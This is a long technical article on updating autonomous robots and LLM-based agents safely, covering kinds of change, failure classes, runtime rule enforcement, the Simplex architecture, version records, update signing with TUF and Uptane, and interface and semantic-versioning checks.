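# Safe software updates and version control for autonomous robots and AI agents

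## What changes when a robot or AI agent is updated

A software update for an autonomous robot or an AI agent replaces part of a system that acts on its own. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and moves with little or no human steering. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and carries it out with tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Some robots use an AI agent to plan their actions. Both robots and agents may run for months or years while suppliers and owners change the models, add skills and fix faults.

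A new version that does its task better can still break other software, need wider permissions, behave more dangerously or make failures harder to undo. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 355 papers on building and maintaining agents. It treats an agent as a complete software system, because the agent's behaviour comes from the model and the programs, settings and tool interfaces around it. A change to any of these can disrupt behaviour that people had already accepted. The survey also found that controlled evaluations are common in this research, while evidence from sustained operation is more limited.

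### Modules and versions

Much of the vocabulary for updating robots comes from a research group at the Harbin Institute of Technology and its partners. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) describe a robot as one lasting planner that calls on replaceable skills. They tested the idea on a simulated arm that grasps, aligns and places objects.

A module is a part of the system that engineers can replace separately, such as a grasping skill or the connector to a tool. Each module comes with a manifest, a machine-readable file that lists its version, inputs, outputs, dependencies (the other software it needs), permissions and recovery provisions. The active version is the one now in control. A candidate version exists but may not yet take control, and in Qin and colleagues' prototype, the planner cannot access it. An execution trace is the recorded sequence of inputs,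 actions, tool calls and results from one run. Traces in the prototype also include the duration, the number of retries and each time an action triggered a rule.

Some robots have no separate grasping skill to replace, because a single large model turns camera images directly into arm movements. Qin and colleagues call this the strongest architectural objection to their scheme. They respond by treating each new version of the whole model as the candidate, which keeps the checks but makes it harder to find the part that caused a problem.

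### The kinds of change

The table shows how each kind of change could affect the behavior of two imagined systems, a factory arm with a gripper and an agent that writes and runs code.

| What changes | Factory arm | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The grasping model picks a different grip point for the same part | The model writes different code for the same request |
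| Prompts and settings | The planner orders its steps differently | The model reasons for longer or shorter before it acts |
| Skills | A new grasping routine closes the gripper harder | A stored procedure for testing code runs other commands |
| Tool connectors | The stock database returns positions in another unit | The same call has a different default effect |
| Control code | The arm takes another path to the same point | The program drops part of the history that the model needs |
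| Firmware (software built into the hardware) | The motors respond differently to a stop signal | Little direct effect; changes to the operating system matter more |
| Rule files | A speed limit or a forbidden zone moves | More commands run without a person's approval |
| Calibration | The gripper arrives beside the point that the software computed | No close counterpart |
| Stored memory | The arm reaches for a bin that has since moved | The agent calls a tool in a way that no longer works |

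Changes that look minor can matter as much as a new model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a decline in the quality of the company's coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users found the agent less intelligent. On 26 March it released code that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. On 16 April the company added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words.

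The memory bug passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests. The word limit showed no regression in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic could not at first reproduce.

Other changes happen without any action by the owner. Many agents use a model that runs on a supplier's servers, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers may replace the model without changing the address other software uses to reach it. Suppliers publish release notes, but rarely a machine-readable account of changes in behavior. The outside tools that agents use also change this way. Agents commonly reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing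 and calling them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the MCP registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so it has no record of changes in what a tool does.

In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) give an example of a tool update changing the result of the same request. When an agent asks the connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, to create a repository and gives only a name, version 1.3.0 of the connector creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the ways of calling a tool stored in an agent's memory also become invalid when the tool's interface changes, and that few systems check for this.

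An update can also change a robot's physical calibration. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of industrial arms, measures the exact geometry of each arm in the factory. Its *ur_calibration* package passes those measurements to outside control software. According to the package's documentation, the tip of the arm may be off by centimetres without them. An update that replaced the measurements with generic values would therefore shift every movement, even though the grasping skill stayed the same.

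### Producing, installing and acting

Three questions about a new version are easy to confuse: how to produce a better one, whether it may be installed, and whether an installed version may take a particular action now.

*Learning Without Losing Identity* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes improving a robot's skills through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), imitation of demonstrations, and a language model that rewrites the skill's code. In simulation, average task success rose from 32.4% to 91.3% over 20 rounds. A new version of a skill replaced the old one if it reached a minimum level of performance on recent tasks held back for testing. This test filters out badly trained versions, but it does not show whether a successful version needs wider permissions or whether an operator can still stop it safely.

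An installation check is any test that determines whether a candidate version may become the active one. The result depends on the deployment setting, meaning the conditions of use. For example, a grasping skill that is acceptable in simulation or behind a fence may be unacceptable beside people.

Runtime enforcement checks each action of an installed version while it is running and blocks those that break a rule.

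### Four ways an update can fail

Qin and colleagues sort the failures of an unchecked update into four classes. They derived the classes by reasoning about what a robot needs to stay under control, then built the faults in their experiments to match, so the experiments cannot show that the list is complete. Real incidents fit the classes, though some only loosely.

The most obvious failure after an update is that the robot or agent can no longer call other software, or other software can no longer call it. In July 2026, a revision of MCP removed the opening handshake between a client and a tool server. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, probed a random sample of 1,000 registered servers. On 24 November, they could identify the protocol version for 549 servers, and 400 of those (73%) showed support only for the old one. An agent updated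 to use only the new version could not have worked with those 400. Wang and colleagues advise clients that need to work with many servers to keep the old handshake as a fallback.

An update may also make the rules that constrained the previous version inadequate. Desktop Commander is a tool that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, the agent supplied a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also lets it choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) explains that every old call still works, so a test of the interface finds nothing wrong. But a rule about commands that was written for one shell is no longer enough to control what runs once the agent can choose another.

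Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) describes a fault in robot arm software versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0. Some communication services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled. Some of these also accepted remote commands while a person was guiding the arm from a handheld control panel, when the robot should reject all remote commands. The arm could then move unexpectedly and cause serious injury. This would require someone to have opened network ports that are closed by default, and an outside party to connect and move the robot while the operator was within reach. The company judged this unlikely and had no customer reports of it.

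Worse behaviour is harder to define, because the new version may be better on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks. Average accuracy could rise while the new model failed on items the old one had answered correctly, and no single measurement predicted which ones. If the machine moves, one such failure may be enough to hurt someone. In June 2026 the German firm Munevo recalled powered-wheelchair equipment because a software issue could put the drive out of calibration. The wheelchair might then veer off its path, collide or tip over. The US Food and Drug Administration lists the cause as a software design change.

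The last class covers updates that leave people unable to stop the system safely, switch to a fallback or restore the old version. Universal Robots' *Product Notice* (2025) describes a mild case. With certain software versions, pressing the emergency stop still halted the arm but might not cut the power to its motors, although the relevant standard requires it to. The company called the error highly unlikely and saw no risk of injury, because the safety system kept monitoring the halted arm and would cut the power if it moved.

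With the GitHub connector, restoring an earlier version can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent requests a repository under version 1.4.0, expecting it to be private, and the request waits for a person's approval. If an operator restores version 1.3.0 before the request is approved, the unchanged request produces a public repository. Kim and Kang reproduced this in a test deployment that recorded requests without creating real repositories, and every waiting request switched from private to public.

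### Where web-service practice stops helping

Companies that run websites have long made frequent updates. They typically send a small share of traffic to the new version, compare its error rate and response time with the old version's, and return all traffic to the old version if the new one does worse. This works well when each request is independent of the others and either version can handle it.

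That assumption is already hard to maintain for software agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains that an agent may be at any point in a long task when an update arrives, and that small changes can cascade into large behavioural ones. To avoid disrupting agents mid-task, Anthropic runs the old and new versions side by side and gradually moves work to the new one.

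Two software versions cannot drive the same robot arm's motors at once. The new version can receive the same sensor readings as the active one and produce commands that the arm does not execute, but the effect of those commands on a real object can then only be predicted. An owner of many robots can update a few of them first. Even so, *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) lists complications that cloud services largely avoid, including intermittent connections, mixed hardware and safety limits that apply during the rollout.

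Physical effects also outlast the software that caused them. Blocking a message has no physical effect, but *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives dropped objects and collisions as examples of actions that software cannot undo. Restoring the old version restores only the code. A robot arm may still be holding a part or pressing against a surface, and it must reach a safe position before the old version can resume. This problem is easy to miss in a simulator, which can reset the whole scene instantly.

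An update can improve the measured results while making a robot less safe. In an example from Qin and colleagues, version 1.3 of a grasping skill grips harder than version 1.2 and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. It grasps faster and succeeds more often, so a web-style monitor would approve it. But the share of abnormal events, mostly forces close to the limit, rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for returning to the old version relied on the skipped alignment check. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible because a success rate doesn't measure how close each grasp came to an accident.

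Qin and colleagues expect robot builders to borrow web engineers' existing tools for storing versions, rolling back updates and keeping an audit trail. Robot builders still have to add a way to compare behaviour between versions, a realistic place to test, and acceptance limits that fit the deployment setting.

### The order of work

Engineers first record every version now running, along with its permissions and software dependencies. They then compare the candidate version with the active one, first by inspection and then through execution traces. If they find nothing disqualifying, they test the candidate, starting where it cannot affect the real world. Someone with authority over the deployment setting decides whether to install it, and operators watch it closely once it is in control. If it causes problems, they restore the old version, which is possible only if they kept that version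 and tested the rollback before installing the new one.

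## Why limits on a running system do not replace checks before installation

An owner cannot safely install each new version at once and rely on rules that block dangerous actions while the system runs, because an update can do harm without attempting any forbidden action. Such rules are still useful because they apply to whichever version is in control and respond to what the system actually does, which no test can fully predict.

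### From a proposed action to a movement

*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, by Qin and colleagues, describes runtime enforcement for a robot whose planner has no direct access to the motors. The planner can only submit a request that names a module, such as a grasping skill, and gives details like the target object, speed and force. Separate software first checks the module's manifest to see whether the robot may use that module in the current deployment setting. It then checks the details against the rules on speed, force, forbidden zones and repeated attempts.

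The rule check can allow the action, block it, refer it to a person or change it to fit the rules. For example, when a robot fetches an object from a space it shares with people, the check might reduce the force and speed of the grasp, so the planner does not have to make a new plan.

Monitoring continues while the arm moves, because a movement that was acceptable at the start can become dangerous. In the fetching example, the software pauses the robot when a person walks up to it and resumes the movement once the person has left. If the grasp then becomes unstable, a recovery routine repositions the object safely. Depending on the settings, a person may have to approve risky actions in advance, and may be able to interrupt the robot or take over the controls. If the checking software crashes, the robot halts.

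Qin and colleagues tested the design in 1,000 simulated trials. The checks before movement blocked 96.2% of unauthorised requests and no legitimate ones, although the researchers note that their simulation separated the two unusually clearly. Monitoring during movement missed 38.7% of violations, including about three quarters of the cases in which a person came too close. These figures largely reflect how the researchers set up the simulation. The simulated monitor detected a violation with a probability equal to a sensitivity setting, and it ignored nearby people unless the robot was set for shared spaces. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how many violations real sensors would catch.

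Software agents need a similar gate between deciding and acting. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing the rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions under which it applies) and an enforcement (what happens then). In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son, Bob. The rule triggers before any transfer and checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the agent must wait for the user to confirm, which protects against paying a different Bob. A rule can also stop the task, run a prepared action or make the language model re-examine its plan.

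AgentSpec's rules take a few milliseconds to evaluate, while the coding agent in the tests ran for 25 seconds on average. They also work well on the risks they are written to cover. In a benchmark of household tasks for a robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that may get wet, covered 96 hazardous cases.

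But that rule triggers only on an action called "pour". If an update added an action for tipping a container, the rule would not apply, and the robot could tip water over a laptop. Rules written by a language model had similar gaps. The model tended to treat only the files named in its examples as sensitive, so its rules missed other files of the same kind.

Rules can also cover a sequence of steps. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks an agent's progress through a pattern of events. For instance, after an agent requests a bank transfer, a manager must approve it within 60 seconds, or the system registers a violation and may restrict the agent. In 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts as they happened. Language models generated these scenarios and judged the results, so the figures may not carry over to real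 agents.

### A grip that breaks no rule

In Qin and colleagues' example, version 1.3 of the grasping skill grips with 40% more force than before and skips the alignment check, but it breaks no runtime rule. The robot has permission to use the skill when the planner requests a grasp, the force is still below the hard safety limit, and the alignment check was optional. The arm therefore completes this grasp and every later one without a violation for the monitor to respond to.

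The rise in abnormal events from 5% to 18% appears only when someone compares the two versions. No runtime rule detects the damage to the rollback procedure either, because that damage has no effect until an operator tries to restore the old version, probably after something has gone wrong.

The example is hypothetical, and no such incident has been reported from the field. Qin and colleagues write that 6 of the 24 faulty candidates in their simulation showed "exactly this pattern", but their scores for individual candidates do not support this. The candidates they rejected for worse behaviour complied with every rule, as in the example, but kept full marks for recovery. Another group scored slightly lower on rules, behaviour and recovery, and passed the first screening. The simulation therefore includes updates that obey the rules and behave worse, but none that also clearly damage rollback.

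An engineer could tighten the force limit to just above what version 1.2 normally uses, so that the rule check would block or weaken version 1.3's grasps. To choose that limit, the engineer must first compare the versions by measuring the old version's normal force and finding that the new version exceeds it. The missing alignment check would need a separate rule. Engineers can write a runtime rule for a difference between versions only after they have found that difference some other way.

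### Why a monitor cannot judge "no worse than before"

There is also a theoretical reason for this gap. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. If the mechanism works by stopping a run that is about to break the policy, it must be possible to judge each run on its own. Let Σ be the set of runs a system can produce, and let p be a test that a single run σ either passes or fails. The policy must then have this form:

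P(Σ) is true only if p(σ) is true for every run σ in Σ.

The monitor's decisions can also depend only on the steps taken so far, because the rest of the run has not happened yet. The rule "the gripper never exceeds its force limit" meets both conditions. *More Enforceable Security Policies* extends the theory to monitors that insert or suppress actions without ending the program, much as a robot's rule check can lower the force of a grasp. These monitors still work on one sequence of actions at a time.

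"No worse than the old version" has a different form. Let a(σ) be 1 if a run contains an abnormal event and 0 if it does not. The requirement is then:

average of a over the new version's runs ≤ average of a over the old version's runs + d,

where d is the increase that the owner will tolerate. No single run can satisfy or break this requirement, because it concerns two whole sets of runs. Computer scientists call a requirement on sets of runs a hyperproperty. A limit on a website's average response time is a familiar example.

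No test of single runs can replace a comparison of the old and new versions. Suppose a monitor accepts every grasp the old version makes, including the 5% with an abnormal event. If the new version makes the same kinds of grasp but makes the abnormal ones more often, the monitor will accept all of its grasps too, because it already accepts each kind. A monitor strict enough to reject abnormal grasps would also stop the old version about once in every twenty grasps.

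However, if we treat the robot's whole working life as one long run, "no more than six abnormal grasps in each batch of 50" becomes a rule about that run, and a monitor can enforce it by keeping count. Monitoring after activation often works this way.

However, the monitor can respond only after the abnormal grasps have happened. If the rates are those in the gripper example and one grasp does not affect the next, version 1.2 would break this rule in about 1% of batches and version 1.3 in about 82%. The monitor would therefore usually catch the new version within 50 grasps, but only on the seventh abnormal one. That may be acceptable for a robot behind a fence, but it is much less acceptable for a robot beside people or an agent whose abnormal events consist of sending private files to strangers. An installation check can collect the same counts while the candidate has no control over the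 real system, and a statistical comparison can then show whether the difference between versions is larger than chance would explain.

MI9 includes a more elaborate version of such a count. It records which tools the agent uses for each goal, how often and in what order, then measures how far recent behaviour has moved from this baseline. Wang and colleagues treat a large shift only as a reason for closer scrutiny, because agents also change their behaviour for good reasons.

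If operators keep the old version's baseline after an update, the monitoring system can reveal what the update changed, once the new version has acted often enough. If they start a new baseline on the day of the update, the system treats the new version's behaviour as normal and detects only later departures from it.

### What installation checks cannot foresee

Wang and colleagues argue that runtime enforcement is necessary even after thorough installation checks, because agents revise their plans and combine tools in ways that nobody can fully anticipate before deployment. A language model may also encounter instructions, web pages and tool errors that no tester thought to include.

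Qin and colleagues list several ways in which their installation checks could fail. A manifest may leave out an assumption the module depends on. The tests may use shorter tasks, cleaner sensor readings or different objects than the robot will encounter at work. An acceptance limit may be too loose. A rollback that seemed possible may fail because the stored state has become corrupted. In their simulation, the first screening accepted 6 of 24 faulty candidates, all 6 of them close to the acceptance limits, and left later stages to catch them.

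Conditions can also change after a sound decision to install. A motor may slow down, a sensor may become noisier, or the factory may start handling a different part. A runtime limit can stop the arm then, which earlier test results cannot do.

A strong runtime limit also reduces how much testers have to prove before installation. Suppose a separate safety controller stops an arm whenever it exceeds a set speed. Without that controller, the testers would need evidence that the candidate never moves the arm too fast, which is practically impossible to get for a large learned model. With it, they need to show that the candidate cannot bypass or reconfigure the safety controller, and that a sudden stop is safe, since an arm that stops abruptly may drop what it is carrying.

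Likewise, if a software agent's account has no permission to delete files, testers do not have to try every instruction that might lead it to delete one. This is true only while the limit covers everything the new version can do. When Desktop Commander began to let agents choose the shell, a rule written for one shell no longer controlled every command, so engineers need to compare permissions before they rely on an existing limit.

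Where to place the limit depends on the machine. Qin and colleagues note that separate checking software may be too slow for reflexes such as avoiding a collision, so the motor controller or the hardware should handle these. If a single model turns camera images directly into movement, there are no requests for individual skills that software could check, so engineers can instead limit the speed of the hand or the space in which it moves.

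### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture uses a strong runtime limit to make software upgrades safer. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software while the machine keeps running. It combines an upgraded controller, an older or simpler one that engineers trust, and a switch that selects which one is in control. The trusted controller may be slow or clumsy, but it is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. Qin and colleagues name Simplex as a forerunner of their design.

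One example is a cart that moves back and forth along a track to keep a pole upright. The cart is in a safe state as long as the pole has not tilted too far and the cart has not reached the end of the track. But in some safe states, the trusted controller can no longer prevent a failure. For example, the pole may be within the permitted angle but falling too fast to catch. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller region, R, of the states from which the trusted controller can keep the cart safe from then on.

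The upgraded controller drives the cart while the state stays well inside R. Many times a second, the switch estimates which states the cart could reach before the next check. If any lie outside R, the trusted controller takes over while it can still recover. A programming error and a badly trained model both show up as movement towards the edge of R, so the switch does not need to identify the fault. Engineers still have to verify the trusted controller, the boundary of R and the timing of the switch, but they can try an upgraded controller without proving it correct.

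All of this depends on how accurately the engineers modelled the machine when they calculated R. If the real pole is heavier than in the model, or the motor has worn, R will include states from which the trusted controller cannot recover, and the switch will act too late.

Shared parts are another weakness. An update that puts a position sensor out of calibration gives wrong readings to both controllers and the switch. If the controllers run on the same computer, the system must prevent the upgraded one from overwriting the trusted one's memory or using up its processing time. A change to the trusted controller or the switch needs its own check before installation, because they have no backup.

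Many tasks also lack a simple controller that can keep the system safe from every relevant position. A robot arm holding a pan of hot oil over a worker cannot safely stop or let go. Nobody can calculate how close most software agents are to sending a message they should not send, and no trusted controller can take the message back once it is sent.

The nearest counterpart for agents is to restrict them in stages. MI9 can add human checkpoints, let an agent finish its current task without planning another, make its tools read-only, or move it to an environment where tool calls have no real effect. Wang and colleagues prefer these measures to an immediate shutdown because a trading agent that stops halfway may expose its owner to losses.

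Version 1.3 of the grasping skill would probably not trigger a Simplex switch to the trusted controller. If engineers used the same force limit to set the boundary of R, the harder grip would stay inside it. Simplex can keep a bad upgrade from taking the robot out of the safe region, but it does not compare how the old and new versions behave within it.

### What each kind of check can detect

The table shows how the checks differ. An owner can combine them, since other checks can catch most of what any one misses.

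| Kind of check | What it examines | When it acts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of manifests and permissions | The inputs, dependencies and permissions that each version declares | Before installation | Undeclared changes, and worse behaviour within the same permissions |
| Trial runs of the candidate | Execution traces from many runs of both versions | Before the candidate takes control | Situations absent from the trials, and physical effects that a simulator gets wrong |
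| Runtime rule on one action | The proposed action and the current conditions | Just before the action | Harm within the limits, and actions that no rule mentions |
| Runtime rule on a sequence | The steps taken so far in one run | During the run | Patterns that nobody has described, and problems that become more frequent across runs |
| Count or drift monitor | Recent runs of the installed version, set against a baseline | After enough runs to reveal a change | The first harmful events, and failures too rare to affect the count |
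| Simplex switch | The physical state of the machine | Before the machine leaves the region from which the trusted controller can recover | Worse behaviour inside that region, and errors in the model or in shared sensors |
| Human approval or override | What the system shows the person, and what the person can observe | Before a risky action, or when the person intervenes | Requests that look ordinary, and events too fast for a person to stop |

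## Recording versions and checking that a new one fits

Engineers need to know exactly what the active version contains before they can compare a candidate with it. A version number is rarely enough. Two robots running version 5.2 of the same software may have different calibration files, and two copies of the same agent may have received different tool definitions. With a complete record, engineers can run the installation check that takes the least effort, which is to confirm that the new version and the rest of the system each provide what the other needs.

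### What a version record contains

A good record lets someone rebuild a past system to investigate an accident or return to a version that worked. Engineers identify each of the system's files by a digest, a fixed-length number computed from the file's contents. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit digest. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. If two robots' weight files have the same digest, the robots have the same weights, whatever the files are called. Nobody can recover a file from its digest, so the owner has to keep the files too.

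| Part of the system | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The weight file and its digest, or the exact name of a hosted model | Investigators test a different model from the one that failed |
| Prompt and settings | The full text and every setting, including defaults | A changed default goes unnoticed |
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions, inputs and default values, as the agent received them | The same request has a different effect |
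| Code | The source version and the digest of the program built from it | The rebuilt program differs from the one that ran |
| Rule files | The limits and permissions in force | Nobody can tell whether the rules allowed an action at the time |
| Calibration | The measured values for each individual robot | The arm reaches beside the part |
| Memory | The version of the storage format, and a copy of the contents | The old code cannot read what the new version stored |
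| Dependencies | The exact version of every library, driver and piece of firmware | A fresh installation fetches newer ones |
| Origin | Who built each part, from what source and with which tools | The owner cannot find the robots that contain a compromised supplier's code |

Car makers already keep part of such a record. A road vehicle contains many small computers, called control units, that run the brakes, locks and other functions. Under Uptane, a standard for securing software updates in road vehicles, each control unit signs a report of the software it is running. The vehicle's main unit combines these reports into a vehicle version manifest, which lists all the software images running in the vehicle.

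The list comes from the vehicle itself, not from the maker's record of what it sent out. The two can differ because owners fit replacement control units from other companies and vehicles miss updates while they are offline. The method requires more verification in large systems. According to *zk-ScalHard* (2026), which proposes a way to combine the signatures, a maker's server has to verify 100 signatures each time a car with 100 control units checks in.

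A robot with separate controllers for its arm, wheels and gripper could report its software in the same way. It would have to report more than a car does, because a list of software images doesn't include an agent's accumulated memories or any prompt its owner edits between updates.

Even a complete record does not make a run repeatable. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and camera images differ slightly from run to run. Investigators can rebuild the system that failed, but they may have to run it many times before it fails again.

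### Hosted models that change under the same name

When a model runs on a supplier's servers, the owner never receives the weights and so cannot compute their digest. If the supplier replaces the model without changing its address, the owner's record shows the same model name before and after, and nothing prompts anyone to run an installation check.

The usual remedy is to use a fixed snapshot of the model. Some suppliers offer a general name, which points to whichever version they currently recommend, and a dated name, which keeps pointing to one version. An owner who uses the dated name decides when to move to a newer model. Engineers can then test the newer snapshot like any other candidate version while the old one stays in control.

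An owner who relies on a snapshot has to trust the supplier to keep it unchanged. A snapshot also fixes only the model, so the supplier can still change the software around it. All three changes that made Anthropic's coding agent worse in spring 2026 were to that surrounding software, so a snapshot would not have prevented them. Owners can look for such changes by regularly sending the same test requests and comparing the answers, although a small set of requests will miss many differences.

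Suppliers also retire old model snapshots. Once they do, nobody outside the supplier can run the model named in the record, so the owner can neither rebuild the old system nor roll back to it. Someone who expects to operate a robot for ten years therefore has a reason to prefer a model whose weights they can download and store, even if hosted models perform better.

### Signatures and stolen keys

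A digest is useful only if the robot gets the right one. An attacker who can replace a file on a download server can also replace the digest published beside it. Developers therefore add a digital signature, which they compute from the file's digest with a private key that they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

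If a company signs everything with one key, whoever steals that key can send software to every robot the company has sold. The Update Framework is a specification designed to limit such damage. Its core ideas come from work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. The framework divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

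- The targets role signs a list of the approved files, with their digests and sizes.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of all such lists, so that an attacker cannot combine files that the developer never released together.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement that identifies the latest snapshot and soon expires. If an attacker blocks new updates, the robot notices that the statement is out of date.
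- The root role signs the list of keys that the robot should trust for the other roles.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay on a connected server that renews the statement automatically. A thief could use it to hide new updates by renewing the statement about an old snapshot until that snapshot expired, but could not use it to approve any software. The Update Framework forbids using keys kept on connected servers for any role that ultimately decides which files a robot will install.

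A role can also require several signatures. Suppose a robot maker gives a targets key to each of three engineers, and two of them must sign a list before its robots accept it. A thief with one engineer's key cannot release anything, and the maker can use the root keys to revoke it. The root keys remain a weakness. If a thief obtains enough of them, the specification advises the maker to assume that attackers have taken over the affected machines, and it calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

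The Update Framework does not specify which approved files each machine should install. Uptane adapts it to vehicles and handles that decision separately from approving the software. An image repository holds the software and the signed lists of approved files, while a Director repository looks up each vehicle in an inventory and signs instructions for it. According to *ASSURED* (2018), the Director ties these instructions to the serial number of each control unit, so an instruction for one car's brakes won't work in another car.

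The Director has to sign on demand, so its keys must be available to a running server. An attacker who takes over that server still cannot introduce new software to a control unit that performs the full check, because the unit also compares each file with the image repository's signed list. The attacker can only choose among genuine files, but can still do some harm by choosing versions that do not work together or an old version with a known fault.

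Uptane assumes that no attacker controls both repositories. Control units with little memory or computing power may check only the Director's instructions and rely on the main unit to check the rest. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) says many in the industry consider Uptane a de facto standard, but reports that researchers who analysed the protocol mathematically found several flaws and disclosed them to the Uptane Alliance.

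### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file is safe. Uptane's scope excludes malicious code inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems developers use to build software. In both cases the developer signs the harmful file as usual, and every signature check succeeds.

According to a news item on the *@beyondnet/evolith-contracts* page of Socket, a software security company, attackers published ten malicious versions of a programming tool on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. All ten had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built.

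An update can also be harmful without any attacker. The Universal Robots software with the remote-command fault came from the company itself, and version 1.3 of the grasping skill would carry its developer's genuine signature.

Signatures nevertheless make the other installation checks more useful. Test results apply only to the exact files that engineers tested. If the engineers record the digests of those files and the robot refuses any file with a different digest, it installs only the version they tested.

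### Whether the new version fits

Robot software often comes from several developers who have never met. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of tools that lets separately written programs exchange messages of agreed types. ROS can confirm that one program sends a position and another is written to receive one, but not that both measure it from the same point.

In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured the result of such a mismatch in a running ROS 2 system. One program gave an object's position relative to the robot's base, and another read the same numbers as a position relative to the camera. The camera was about half a metre from the base and faced a different way, so the robot would have reached for a point 1.30 metres from the object. Both programs had declared their reference point, so comparing the declarations would have revealed the problem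 before the robot moved. These mistakes are common. Kate and colleagues (2021, cited by Qin and colleagues) used a checking tool called PhysFrame and found 190 inconsistent reference points in 180 public ROS projects.

An interface check makes this comparison for everything a module needs and provides. The engineer checks that types and units match, for example that a module expecting a force in newtons receives it in newtons. The engineer also checks the preconditions, which must be true before the module starts, such as the gripper being open and the object being less than a metre away. Timing matters too, because a navigation module that expects frequent position updates will steer by old positions if the updates come too slowly.

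Resources include sensors, motors and computing power, and some of them can serve only one module at a time. Qin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated wheeled robot. Each program worked correctly when it ran alone. When one program controlled the wheels, the robot advanced between 0.37 and 0.77 metres in four seconds. When a second program also sent commands to the same wheels, the robot advanced no more than 0.08 metres and turned in a direction that neither program intended.

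The last item is dependencies, where the version matters as well as the name. According to Fischer-Nielsen and colleagues (2020), about one in seven ROS bugs comes from misusing dependencies.

An update can fail this check even if its inputs stay the same. In an example from *ECM Contracts*, version 2.0 of a grasping module accepts the same instructions as version 1.0, but it uses a learned model that needs a graphics processor, so it cannot run on a robot without one. After a failed grasp, version 1.0 tries the same grip again with more force, while version 2.0 tries a different grip. A supervising program written for the old kind of retry may misinterpret the new movements.

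Qin and colleagues write the check for an update as a list of conditions that must all hold:

UpgradeCompat = DepSat ∧ DepPreserve ∧ PermDeltaSafe ∧ ResDeltaSafe ∧ RecDeltaSafe

DepSat means that the robot has the software the new version needs. DepPreserve means that every module that relied on the old version can rely on the new one. The other three conditions concern changes in permissions, resources and recovery, which do not automatically block the update. For example, if the new version needs more computing power, someone has to confirm that the robot has it, and if it needs a new permission, someone has to approve it again.

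The same questions apply to a software agent's tools. A connector might start reading a time limit in milliseconds instead of seconds, or start requiring an account the agent does not have. In both cases, old requests would still have the correct form.

All of this depends on truthful and complete manifests. Qin and colleagues' checker compares declarations and does not examine the code behind them, so a module that declares metres but sends millimetres will pass. It also compares reference points by name, so it can miss a conflict between them if a developer has used custom names. Writing a manifest seems to take little work, at least for someone who knows robots. The evidence is a single trial, in which a co-author who had not helped design the checker wrote a complete manifest for a grasping module in 24 minutes.

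### What version numbers promise

Developers use version numbers to summarize the result of such a check. In semantic versioning, a widely used convention, a version has three numbers, as in 2.1.0. Developers raise the last number for a bug fix, the middle one for an addition that leaves existing uses working, and the first one for a change that may break them. Other software can then declare the range of versions it accepts. For example, a navigation module in *ECM Contracts* accepts any version of the robot's runtime software from 2.1 up to, but not including, 3.0.

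The convention is only as reliable as the developers' judgement. Qin and colleagues summarise several studies of large software libraries. Jezek and colleagues (2015) found that many upgrades of Java libraries broke programs that had used the earlier version. Venturini and colleagues (2023) found that breaking changes on npm reached other packages even through releases numbered as harmless. Ochoa and colleagues (2022) found that releases in Maven Central, the main public store of Java libraries, often violated the convention, but most programs that used those libraries were unaffected because they didn't use the parts that had changed.

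For agents, the more serious problem is that a change can follow the convention as developers usually understand it and still affect them. The GitHub connector raised only the middle number of its version when it changed whether new repositories are public or private by default. Every old request still worked, so a developer could reasonably consider the release compatible. Desktop Commander raised only the last number, from 0.1.34 to 0.1.35, when it let agents choose the shell. Semantic versioning does not guarantee compatibility between versions that begin with zero, and many agent tools still have such version numbers.

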